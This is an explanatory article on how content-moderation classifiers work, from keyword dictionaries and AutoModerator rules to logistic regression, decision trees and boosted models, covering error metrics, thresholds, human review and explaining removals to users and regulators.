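# Interpretable and black-box text classifiers in content moderation, and the law on explaining automated decisions

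## How automated moderation works and who needs an explanation

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on a website. Large platforms and many newspapers receive far more text than their staff can read, so they do much of the sorting with a text classifier, a program that takes a text and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that a comment is hateful. A person can read some classifiers in full, such as a list of banned words, but not a large language model, and language models now do a growing share of moderation. This difference matters most when someone wants to know why a comment was removed, and EU law requires platforms to give reasons for removals.

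Two invented comments show why the sorting is hard. "These people are vermin" breaks a rule against hate speech, while "My neighbour was called vermin on the bus today" contains the same word but reports abuse and breaks no rule. Philosophers of language call this the difference between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often classifiers wrongly flagged replies that quote hateful claims to rebut them. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, flagged 20% of these replies as hateful, and GPT-4, the most accurate system in the test, flagged about 9%. Those models are now several generations old, but in November 2026 Meta employees said that the company's newer AI systems still miss nuance, particularly outside English, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation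 Said to Be Severely Broken*.

### From post to appeal

Suppose a reader posts comment A under a news article and the classifier gives it a score of 0.94. Another system then acts on that score. At Facebook and Instagram, according to their owner, Meta (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to human reviewers. The simplest such system compares the score with set thresholds. If the news site removes everything above 0.9 and sends everything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator, comment A is removed immediately. Comment B, which scores 0.7, goes to a moderator, who reads it and allows it. A comment that scores 0.1 is published without review.

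Real systems use other conditions besides the classifier's score. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, triggers human review based on a post's content type and view count as well as its score. Systems can also test for harmless posts rather than harmful ones. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) separates posts that users have reported from the general stream. Reported posts are likely to be harmful, so the software removes the clearest cases and sends the rest to people. The general stream is too large for staff to read in full, so there the software lets posts that are very probably harmless skip inspection.

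*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, with a target of 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, so without the human error rate they do not show how many mistakes remain.

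After removing content, the platform notifies its author, who can usually appeal. Sources disagree about whether people decide these appeals at Meta. Meta wrote in March, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI.

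### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag a comment that breaks no rule (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Accuracy, the share of all comments it classifies correctly, does not distinguish between these errors, so it is a poor guide when violations are rare.

If 1% of a million comments break the rules, a classifier that correctly sorts 95% of violations and 95% of permitted comments will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 violations. It will also flag 5% of the 990,000 permitted comments, or 49,500, so about five of every six comments it flags are permitted. The table compares this result with that of the same classifier at a stricter threshold, for which the figures are invented but plausible, and with that of a program that never flags anything.

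| | Flag above 0.5 | Flag above 0.9 | Flag nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-breaking comments flagged | 9,500 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Rule-breaking comments missed | 500 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted comments flagged | 49,500 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Permitted comments left alone | 940,500 | 987,000 | 990,000 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 16.1% | 66.7% | undefined |
| Recall | 95.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
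| F1 | 27.5% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 62.5% | 81.4% | 49.7% |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that really break the rules, which is 9,500 out of 59,000 in the first column. Recall is the share of rule-breaking comments that the classifier flags, which is 9,500 out of 10,000. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays low if either of them is low. Treating "permitted" as the label to find gives a second F1, which is 97.4% in the first column. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 27.5% and 97.4%. Because it weights the rare and common classes equally, a program that flags nothing scores poorly on macro-F1, even though its 99% accuracy beats that of the real classifier in the first column.

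Precision is low because violations are rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. If 10% of the comments broke the rules, the same classifier would have a precision of 68%. At 1%, it would reach 90% precision only if it wrongly flagged about one permitted comment in 940, instead of one in twenty. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes the same point about accounts involved in child sexual abuse, which are rarer still.

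One per cent is not an extreme assumption. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) used 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which raters had judged toxic. A crude filter they built from ten keywords was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated tools. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read this as precision and recall, reported separately. A single figure, even F1, can hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

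The choice of denominator can also make a platform's moderation look more accurate. At the 0.9 threshold in the table, the classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of all comments, but those mistakes make up a third of the comments it flags. In March 2026, Meta stated in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced in a quarter. Its later *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was taken against content that broke no rule. The two statements are compatible because their denominators differ. The precision figure does not measure a classifier alone, since Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines it over the combined work of software and reviewers.

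An outside auditor can estimate precision by rereading a sample of removed posts, but recall is harder to estimate because the auditor has to search everything the platform left up for the few violations it missed.

### Where to set the threshold

Moving from the first column of the table to the second spares 46,500 permitted comments and lets through 3,500 more violations. The comments and the classifier are the same in both columns. *AppealMod* (2023), a study of how moderators handle appeals from banned users, gives a small real example. A toxicity classifier marked 79 appeals in one group as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, 58 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.9.

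The right threshold for flagging a comment depends on what happens to it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) ran 97 classifiers over Reddit comments and flagged a comment when at least 80 of them agreed. This bar was deliberately low, because human annotators checked every flagged comment and could reject false alarms. Where removal is automatic, a false alarm takes down an acceptable comment. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). The change accepted lower recall in return for higher precision.

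If a platform can put a price on each mistake, the threshold follows from arithmetic. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets it out. Let p be the probability that a comment is toxic. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed violation, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Removal is the cheaper choice when p exceeds

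cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation).

Yadav's main example gives a missed violation a weight of 5 and a wrongful removal a weight of 1, which puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 0.17. A platform that considered a wrongful removal nine times worse than a missed violation would set it at 0.9. The weights are value judgments, so a platform can't get them by measuring the classifier.

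The formula also assumes that the score is a true probability, which it often isn't. In the table, only 7% of the comments that score between 0.5 and 0.9 break the rules. Yadav found a similar gap in a cheap commercial classifier. On average, only 49% of human raters had called a comment toxic when the classifier scored it 0.97.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Most systems use two thresholds and send comments that score between them to moderators. With Yadav's prices and a cost of 0.5 for each human review, a platform does best to publish comments that score below 0.1, remove those above 0.5 and send the rest to moderators. In the table's example, 50,000 comments score between 0.5 and 0.9. If moderators read all of them and made no mistakes, the site would remove 9,500 rule-breaking comments and 3,000 permitted ones, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 76%. The moderators would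 read about thirteen permitted comments for every one that broke the rules.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of choosing which comments to send to moderators who can read only a few. Sites commonly send the comments with the highest scores. The alternative is to send those with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. This gave the better overall result in tests with simulated moderators who could read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. They calculated the accuracy of the whole system as the model's accuracy plus the product of the share of comments reviewed and the share of those that the model would have got wrong. For the 50,000 comments above, that is 95% + 5% × 93%, or 99.65%.

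Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, turned the idea into a rule: keep the model's label if its uncertainty is below a set limit, and otherwise ask a person. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, this raised F1 from 94.1% to 99.37% while people reviewed 23.9% of the texts. At that rate, people would have to read 239,000 comments on a site with a million. Like the earlier work, the study assumed that moderators never make mistakes. Its F1 pools both classes, which makes it equal to accuracy for a yes-or-no label, so it is not comparable with the F1 in the table.

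No routing rule of this kind catches a confident mistake. If comment B scores 0.93 instead of 0.7, the site removes it and no moderator sees it. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that comments which quote or rebut abuse may produce such errors, because the classifier has learned to rely on certain words. In Yadav's study of 142,658 comments, the commercial classifier's uncertainty had almost no relation to disagreement among human raters, and its scores were often most extreme on sarcastic or coded remarks that the raters disagreed about. Counting the classifier's borderline answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, identified the disputed comments much better, but this advantage vanished on a second dataset, from another platform, labelled for hate speech.

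### Readable, secret and too complex

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow every step from input to output, as with a banned-word list. If "vermin" is on the list, the filter removes both A and B, and anyone who has the list can see why. They can also see that removing B was a mistake, so an interpretable model can still be wrong.

A black-box model is one whose workings are either hidden or too large and entangled for a person to follow. A newspaper may keep its word list private so that abusive commenters cannot write around it, but an inspector with access could read it in an afternoon. Meta has published the weights of Llama Guard 3, one of the models in Yadav's comparison, but nobody can read through these roughly eight billion numbers produced by training and say why comment B received its score. A court order to disclose would therefore let outsiders understand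 the word list, but disclosing the language model only lets them run tests, not trace how it reached a score.

A platform can offer a post-hoc explanation for such a model, which is an account of the output that a separate step produces afterwards. For example, a program might highlight "vermin" in comment B. The explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output. Suppose the training data contained many abusive comments about bus passengers, and B would have scored just as high with "late" in place of "vermin". The highlight would then look sensible but be wrong, and a reader who saw only the highlight could not tell.

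### Who is asking

A moderator reviewing comment B needs to know whether it breaks the rule and whether to trust the flag. Moderators often work from highlighted words, which they can check against the comment itself. An explanation is useful to them if it speeds up the decision or draws attention to a likely mistake.

The affected user, whose post or account the platform has restricted, already knows what the comment meant. That user asks which rule it broke, what in it broke the rule, and how to contest the decision. An explanation that changes does little to help. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that a Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that security systems had detected an AI tool reading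 profiles and posts. An organiser preparing an appeal would have needed to know which reason applied.

A regulator or court may ask about one removal, but it may also ask how often the system errs across many removals and whether the errors affect some people more than others. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, the Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally and to explain how its AI tool handles content about each of them. Meta blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that Meta had not fully complied and that the errors varied by candidate, which an explanation of a single post could not confirm or refute.

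## Keyword dictionaries and hand-written rules

The simplest text classifier is a dictionary, a list of words or patterns, sometimes weighted, that people choose and software compares with each comment.

### Matching words and adding weights

Suppose a news site gives "vermin" and "scum" a weight of 3, "filth" a weight of 2 and "idiot" a weight of 1, and removes any comment whose weights total more than 2. The software first normalises the comment by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation, so that "VERMIN!" and "vermin" count as the same word. It then splits the text into words, looks each one up, adds the weights of those it finds and compares the total with the threshold.

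| Step | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise | these people are vermin | my neighbour was called vermin on the bus today |
| Split | 4 words | 9 words |
| Match | vermin | vermin |
| Add weights | 3 | 3 |
| Act | remove | remove |

A moderation rule can leave up a comment whose only listed word is "idiot" but remove one that contains both "idiot" and "filth". A plain banned-word list removes any comment that contains at least one listed word.

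Many dictionaries also contain regular expressions, patterns that can each match many different strings. r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer community on Reddit, requires every title to end in a question mark. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) shows how the expression `\?$` checks this. The `\?` stands for a question mark and the `$` for the end of the text. The software has to run such a pattern before it strips the punctuation.

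Patterns can also match harmless words. A search for the letters "ass" finds "class" and "passenger". Programmers usually prevent this by requiring a word boundary on each side, but the filter then misses "jackass" unless someone lists it separately.

### A true reason for the flag

When this filter removes comment B, the word "vermin" and its weight fully explain the decision. Removing that word lowers the total to 0, and replacing any of the other eight words with another unlisted word leaves it at 3. If a comment contains several listed words, the full explanation is those words, their weights and the threshold. The software needs no separate step to produce this explanation, because it is a record of the calculation.

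Moderators value being able to tell community members exactly what went wrong when a filter misfires, which rule-based tools allow (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *ModSandbox*). *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of detection methods, argues that where detection can lead to punishment, an explanation helps people contest errors and guards against abuses of free speech.

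But the reason for the flag may be a poor reason for removal. The site's rule forbids dehumanising people, and the word "vermin" is only evidence that someone may have done so. If the site told the person who wrote comment B that the filter matched "vermin", that person would have an accurate explanation and good grounds for an appeal.

When a rule is about a post's form, a pattern can check the rule directly. r/AskReddit, for example, requires titles to end in a question mark, so a title's failure to match that pattern is a sufficient reason to reject it. r/relationshipadvice requires posts to give the age and gender of the people involved in a set format, such as "[24M]", which a pattern can check in the same way.

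### Two published dictionaries

Hatebase was for years the best-known dictionary of hate speech. A Toronto company launched it in 2013 with the Sentinel Project, a genocide-prevention group. Milénio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?* put the list at more than 3,600 terms and reported that Hatebase's software searched the web several times an hour for potentially hateful words and flagged them to charities and social media companies. Hatebase said its data covered more than 95 languages. It also said that answering hate speech was better than censoring it. The company retired the service in 2022 and kept the website as an archive. Researchers continued to use the list, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) included 1,565 Hatebase entries in its starting material.

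HurtLex is based on a list of more than 1,000 Italian "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies. He sorted the words into 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, animals, and physical disabilities. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti made the list machine-readable and used BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, to extend it to 53 languages.

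The main difficulty was deciding which meanings to translate. The Italian word "finocchio" means fennel, but it is also a slur for a gay man and the name of a station on the Rome metro. Experts therefore labelled each sense before translation. Two of them agreed on 87.6% of a sample of 200 senses using three labels. After the researchers split the middle label in two, another pair agreed on only 61%. The project released a strict version with only the offensive senses, and a broader one that includes insulting metaphors and words with negative connotations.

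The strict version leaves "fennel" out of the English list because the experts did not label the vegetable sense offensive. The Italian list still has to include "finocchio" to catch the slur, so it will also match recipes that use fennel. In about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and ethnic minorities, Bassignana and colleagues found that some words in the broader version, such as "terrorismo" (terrorism) and "ladro" (thief), became much rarer as the tweets became more hateful or aggressive. A filter that treated these words as signs of hate would tend to catch the milder tweets.

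### Rules written by moderators

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, known as subreddits, and many of these moderators write their own rules for a program called AutoModerator. Chad Birch, a Reddit moderator, built it in 2013, and Reddit made it a standard tool in 2015. In 2021 it removed 103.6 million posts and comments, 58.9% of everything moderators removed, according to Reddit figures that Song and colleagues cite.

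An AutoModerator rule consists of checks and actions. Some checks search part of a post, such as its title or body, for listed words, phrases or regular expressions. Others test the length of the post, the age of the author's account or the number of user reports. The rule takes its actions, such as removing the post or sending it to a moderator, only if the post meets every check. A tilde in front of a check reverses it, which allows exceptions. A moderator could spare comment B with a rule that requires "vermin" and the absence of "called", but the same rule would also spare "They should be called vermin".

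For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied AutoModerator by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others. They found that the program blocks listed swear words without fail and can show authors what was wrong with a post, as MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) describes. But it also removes posts that discuss an offensive remark, and frustrated users then have to ask a moderator to restore them. Venkatagiri's *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (2020) summarises the study's finding that moderators needed better tools for auditing their rules.

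Song and colleagues interviewed five more moderators and found that their methods for testing rules were primitive. Two of them published posts from spare accounts to see whether AutoModerator caught the posts. After a rule went live, moderators learned of wrongful removals mainly when a user complained or when they searched the log, which one admitted to doing rarely. The researchers built ModSandbox, which runs a draft rule on a community's old posts before the rule takes effect. It highlights which part of the rule matched and uses a machine-learning model to suggest posts the rule may have wrongly caught or missed. In a trial with 20 moderators, those who had the tool wrote more precise rules than those with a basic version. Because the model only finds test cases, the finished rule is as readable as one written without it.

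### Filters written by creators

Professional video creators face the same problem with fewer people to help them. The anti-hate organisation ADL describes interviews with 19 creators on YouTube and other platforms. Most of the word filters they had were little more than a text box. One creator's YouTube list had grown to over 100 phrases. Three creators avoided word filters because they feared losing harmless comments, and 12 wanted to see how many comments each filter caught.

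The researchers responded with FilterBuddy (2022), a free tool for YouTube. When a creator types a new phrase, it shows past comments that the phrase would have caught. One participant was about to ban a swear word until the preview showed that the filter would catch her friend's jokes. FilterBuddy also groups phrases into categories such as "Misogyny", charts what each category catches over time and lets creators import one another's lists. Because people misspell banned words to get past filters, the tool generates spelling variants automatically, as *Take the Power Back* (2026) notes.

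The categories improve the explanation as well as the filter. An author who reads "Matched 'vermin' in the list for racist abuse" can see which rule is at issue, which the matched word alone would not show. The evidence for the tool itself is weaker, consisting of favourable comments from eight creators who tried it.

### How often a match is wrong

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, measured the results of relying on a large dictionary, Hatebase, alone. They drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing Hatebase terms and had at least three people label each one as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. The labellers first read a definition of hate speech and a warning that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

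A majority of labellers agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets. They labelled only 5% of these as hate speech, and were unanimous in doing so for 1.3%. A site that removed every keyword match as hate speech would therefore be wrong about 95% of the time.

That figure depends on what the site bans as well as on the dictionary. Labellers called another 76% of the tweets offensive, so if a site banned all offensive language, about 81% of the matches would be correct. Davidson and colleagues also used a stricter definition of hate speech than an earlier Twitter study, in which 11.6% of tweets counted as hateful. Their sample can't show how much hate speech Hatebase misses, because every tweet in it contained a Hatebase term.

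Some of the false matches came from ordinary words. Hatebase listed "charlie" and "bird", which people rarely use as insults, and listed "India" as a slur. Others came from words that the targeted group had reclaimed. Davidson and colleagues found Black Twitter users using a variant of a racial slur in everyday conversation, and a gay man praising the casting of an "openly queer actor". According to ADL, a public list that Shutterstock created in 2012, and that developers at Slack and Google have used, contains words that LGBTQ+ people use affirmingly about themselves.

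Quotation caused more errors. Several tweets that looked hateful were quoting rap lyrics, and one named the Washington Redskins, as an American football team was then called, to ask why nobody was boycotting the team as racist. The human labellers marked that last tweet as hate speech, probably because they skimmed it and reacted to the word, as people who review keyword matches may also do.

A dictionary also misses abuse that contains no listed word. One tweet in the study said that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States. It called such people filth but used no slur for any particular group, so a list of slurs would not catch it. A dictionary also misses new insults until someone adds them. Software can suggest additions by finding words that people use in similar ways to known slurs, but *Evolving Hate Speech Online* warns that a bad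 starting entry leads to more bad entries. If "India" were on the list, the search would add the names of other countries.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to use a dictionary use a smaller one with higher precision, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase. A smaller dictionary has lower recall, which was the weakness of the ten-keyword filter that Wei and colleagues built.

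### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Keyword dictionaries are still widely used, often to select posts for human review rather than to make the final decision. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together look after more than 400 subreddits. The paper describes AutoModerator's pattern matching as one of two main sources of posts for human review, alongside user reports. On the streaming site Twitch, a broadcaster can keep a list of blocked phrases in addition to a machine-learning filter, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025).

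Dictionary matches can also serve as features in other classifiers, including decision trees. In a 2018 contest to identify misogynistic tweets, a team that supplied HurtLex categories to a trained classifier came first in English and Spanish. *HurtBERT* (Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2020) later added HurtLex features to a neural network. In such systems a match no longer explains the result by itself, because the classifier's training determines how much the match counts.

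Reddit also applies some rules before a post is submitted. Its Post Guidance feature checks a draft against moderators' keywords and patterns, tells the user what is wrong and can block the post until it is fixed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the feature in a randomized experiment with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. Among users who saw it, AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts, and 5.8% more posts were still up after 72 hours, even though users submitted 13% fewer. The number of posts moderators removed by hand barely changed. A matched pattern is most useful to users at this stage, because they can correct a problem such as a missing question mark before their post is removed. The researchers acknowledge that a rule such as "Be kind" is hard to turn into a pattern.

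Upkeep discourages people from using personal word filters. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled social media users, most participants had never used word filters. One who had used them described "constantly updating" hers as new variations of an insult appeared. *Promptimizer* (2025) gave YouTube creators custom filters that went beyond word lists. One creator, who covers natural disasters, used his to find comments pushing conspiracy theories, which YouTube's built-in tools did not single out.

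Reddit now wants language models to take over much of AutoModerator's work. In August 2026 it announced a wider release of Rules Hub, in which a model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Moderators can preview a rule before enabling it and read logs of its actions, according to Social Media Today. A language model may handle comment B better, but unlike a dictionary's log, its log can't identify one word that settled the result. *AppealMod* notes that moderators have resisted such replacements before, partly to keep control over decisions.

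Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has proved with moderators that the replacements work, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit has tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities but says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Some of those communities may still depend on AutoModerator rules whose authors left years ago.

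## Linear models and decision trees

Software works out the weights in a linear model, or the rules in a decision tree, from comments that people have labelled as permitted or rule-breaking. In a dictionary, people choose the words and weights themselves.

### Turning a comment into numbers

These models do arithmetic, so the software first turns each comment into a row of numbers. The simplest method gives every word in the training comments its own column and counts how often the word occurs. Comment A, "These people are vermin", has a 1 in four columns and a 0 in the rest. The method ignores word order, so "You are not vermin, they are" and "They are not vermin, you are" produce the same row.

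Raw counts treat "the" as just as important as "vermin". TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects this by giving higher values to words that few comments contain:

TF-IDF = occurrences of the word in the comment × ln(number of comments ÷ number of comments containing the word)

Suppose a site has a million comments, of which 500,000 contain "the" and 1,000 contain "vermin". Each word occurs once in comment B, so "the" gets a value of ln 2, or 0.69, and "vermin" gets ln 1,000, or 6.91. A high value means only that a word is rare, so "neighbour" would get the same value as "vermin" if it also appeared in 1,000 comments.

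Developers also give columns to short phrases such as "called vermin" to recover some of the word order, but the number of columns then grows quickly. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, as Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. One of their datasets, 2,313 sentences of financial news, contained 39,597 different three-word phrases. Because 91% of these appeared only once, a model can learn little about most of them.

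### Logistic regression

The standard linear model for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression. It takes the comment's features, which are measurable properties such as word counts, and multiplies each one by a weight. It adds the results to a fixed starting value and converts the total, z, into a probability:

z = starting value + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

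During training, the software adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the human labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The weights below are invented and give comments A and B the same scores as in the earlier example.

| Feature | Weight | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting value | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| vermin | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
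| people | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| these | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| called | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| neighbour | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| All other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (z) | | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| Probability | | 0.94 | 0.70 |

As with a dictionary, the calculation is the explanation. "Vermin" added 3.5 to comment B's total, and "called" and "neighbour" took off 0.65. Without "vermin", the probability would fall to 0.07. Anyone with the table can also look for bad weights. For example, "bus" would have a positive weight if the training data contained many abusive comments about bus passengers.

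However, a word's weight does not measure how offensive the word is. If "these" and "people" usually appear together, training could put most of the weight on either one and get nearly the same scores.

Each word also has the same effect wherever it appears. "They should be called vermin" scores 0.75, barely more than comment B, because "called" lowers the total in both. The model can treat the two comments differently only if a developer adds a phrase such as "was called vermin" as a feature, which brings back the problem of rare phrases.

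### Building a decision tree

A decision tree handles combinations more naturally. It sorts comments with a series of yes-or-no checks, and the result of one check determines which comes next. The table below lists ten invented comments with four features that a moderator would understand. The last column shows whether each comment breaks the site's rule against dehumanising people.

| Comment | Listed word | "You" or "your" | Quotation marks | Author had earlier removal | Breaks rule |
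|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people are vermin (A) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| You are scum | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Vermin like them should be driven out | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| You scum, learn to read | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| My neighbour was called vermin on the bus today (B) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| He called her "scum" and nobody objected | yes | no | yes | no | no |
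| You belong in a sewer | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Thank you for this article | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Are you going to the match? | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The minister refused to comment | no | no | no | yes | no |

The software picks the check that leaves the two resulting groups as unmixed as possible. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity. If a share p of a group breaks the rule, its impurity is

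1 − p² − (1 − p)².

Impurity is 0 when all the comments in a group have the same label and 0.5 when they are evenly divided, as the ten comments are at the start. To compare two checks, the software calculates the impurity of the two groups each check produces and averages them, giving more weight to the larger group.

| Check | Comments with "yes" | Comments with "no" | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---:|
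| Listed word | 4 break the rule, 2 do not (0.44) | 1 breaks the rule, 3 do not (0.38) | 0.42 |
| "You" or "your" | 3 break the rule, 2 do not (0.48) | 2 break the rule, 3 do not (0.48) | 0.48 |

The listed word is the better first check, and it is also better than quotation marks (0.44) and earlier removals (0.48). The software then repeats the process within each group. Among the six comments with a listed word, the best check is whether the author has had a comment removed before. All three comments by such authors break the rule. For the remaining three, checking for "you" separates the one violation from comment B and the quotation.

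The site can turn the path for comment A into a reason: "We removed your comment because it contains a listed word and you have had a comment removed before." Comment B also contains a listed word, but it stays up because its author has no earlier removals and it does not address anyone as "you".

Those reasons are accurate, and they show what is wrong with the tree. If the author of comment B had previously had a comment removed, the tree would remove B too. The author could fairly object that an old removal does not make a report of abuse hateful. The tree also misses "You belong in a sewer". Adding more checks on the four features would not help, because that comment has the same values for all four as "Thank you for this article".

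### Trees on raw text

The example works because someone chose four useful features beforehand. With a column for every word, each check can test only one word or phrase. A tree would need separate checks for "vermin", "scum", "filth" and every other insult, and each would separate only the few comments that contain that word. Few comments would be left for training the later checks. In tests by Singh and colleagues, every kind of tree performed worse than the linear models.

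Decision trees trained on raw text tend to grow large, and there is no fixed size at which people stop being able to follow one. A tree with eight levels of checks can have 256 endpoints. It is easy to follow one comment through at most eight checks, but few people could keep all 256 endpoints in mind and say how the tree treats comments in general.

Weight tables can also be too long for anyone to read in full. One film-review dataset that Singh and colleagues used contains about 195,000 different words and phrases of up to three words. A moderator could still check one decision, because a ten-word comment would use at most 27 weights, and an auditor could look up a particular word. Much of the table may be unnecessary, since removing half the weights from a model with four-word phrases slightly improved accuracy on two of their datasets.

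Researchers who design models for people to read use far fewer parts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) limited their models to six features to avoid overloading users. A moderator can manage a set of about a dozen rules but probably could not follow several hundred.

### Forests and boosted trees

Combining many trees usually improves accuracy. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the comments, and usually chooses the feature for each check from a random subset. The trees then make different mistakes, so averaging their outputs cancels out some of those mistakes.

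Gradient boosting builds the trees in sequence. If the first tree scores comment A too low, the second learns to raise the scores of similar comments, and the third corrects the errors that remain. The final score is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

A forest of decision trees is harder to read than a single tree. With 40 trees of eight levels each, it can make 320 checks on a single comment. Every tree contributes to the result, so no single path explains it.

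Babaeianjelodar, Prudhvi and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable and High-Performance Hate and Offensive Speech Detection*, nevertheless describe a boosted model as interpretable. They used XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, to classify more than 80,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. The model's features included a sentiment score, parts of speech, emojis, and hashtag and mention counts. It reached an F1 of 0.75 on hate speech, while three alternatives, two of them neural networks, scored 0.37 or 0.38.

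Much of that lead came from the shortage of hateful tweets, which made up about 6% of the data. The researchers gave rare classes extra weight in XGBoost but describe no such adjustment for the other models. When they cut all three classes to about 5,000 tweets each, XGBoost scored 0.79 on hate speech and the closest alternative scored 0.77. Two of the paper's tables also conflict, with one giving the finished model's F1 as 0.75 for hate speech and the other giving 0.75 for offensive speech. The second table's columns are probably swapped, because it shows an early version of the model finding no offensive tweets, which is more likely to happen with the much rarer hateful ones.

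The claim of interpretability is weaker still. A person can read XGBoost's individual trees, but not the full model that makes the decision. To explain a result, the researchers ran SHAP, a separate program that estimates how much each feature contributed to the score. SHAP can produce the same kind of post-hoc explanation for a neural network. In their example, the word "hate" and the tweet's nouns raised the score for hate speech, while its average number of syllables lowered it. A user could not do much with that information.

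Boosting does not have to produce an unreadable model if the number of parts stays small. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, used a language model to write one short rule at a time as computer code. After each rule, their system, CLIPPER, gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong. It then shows the language model a new sample. The weight of each rule is approximately

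½ × ln(correct matches ÷ wrong matches),

with each match counted according to the current weight of its example. A rule that is right nine times as often as it is wrong gets a weight of 1.1. The finished classifier adds the weights of the rules that match a text to a starting value, and does not use the language model at all.

After training on 750 examples, CLIPPER misclassified 16.4% of texts in tests on spam and on reviews of products, films and businesses, compared with 26.0% for an older rule-learning program that used the same kind of word checks. In separate tests on tables of data, such as credit records, the median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules. Kumar and colleagues did not test CLIPPER on hate speech, where a few rules may not be enough.

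### A tree to explain a language model's mistakes

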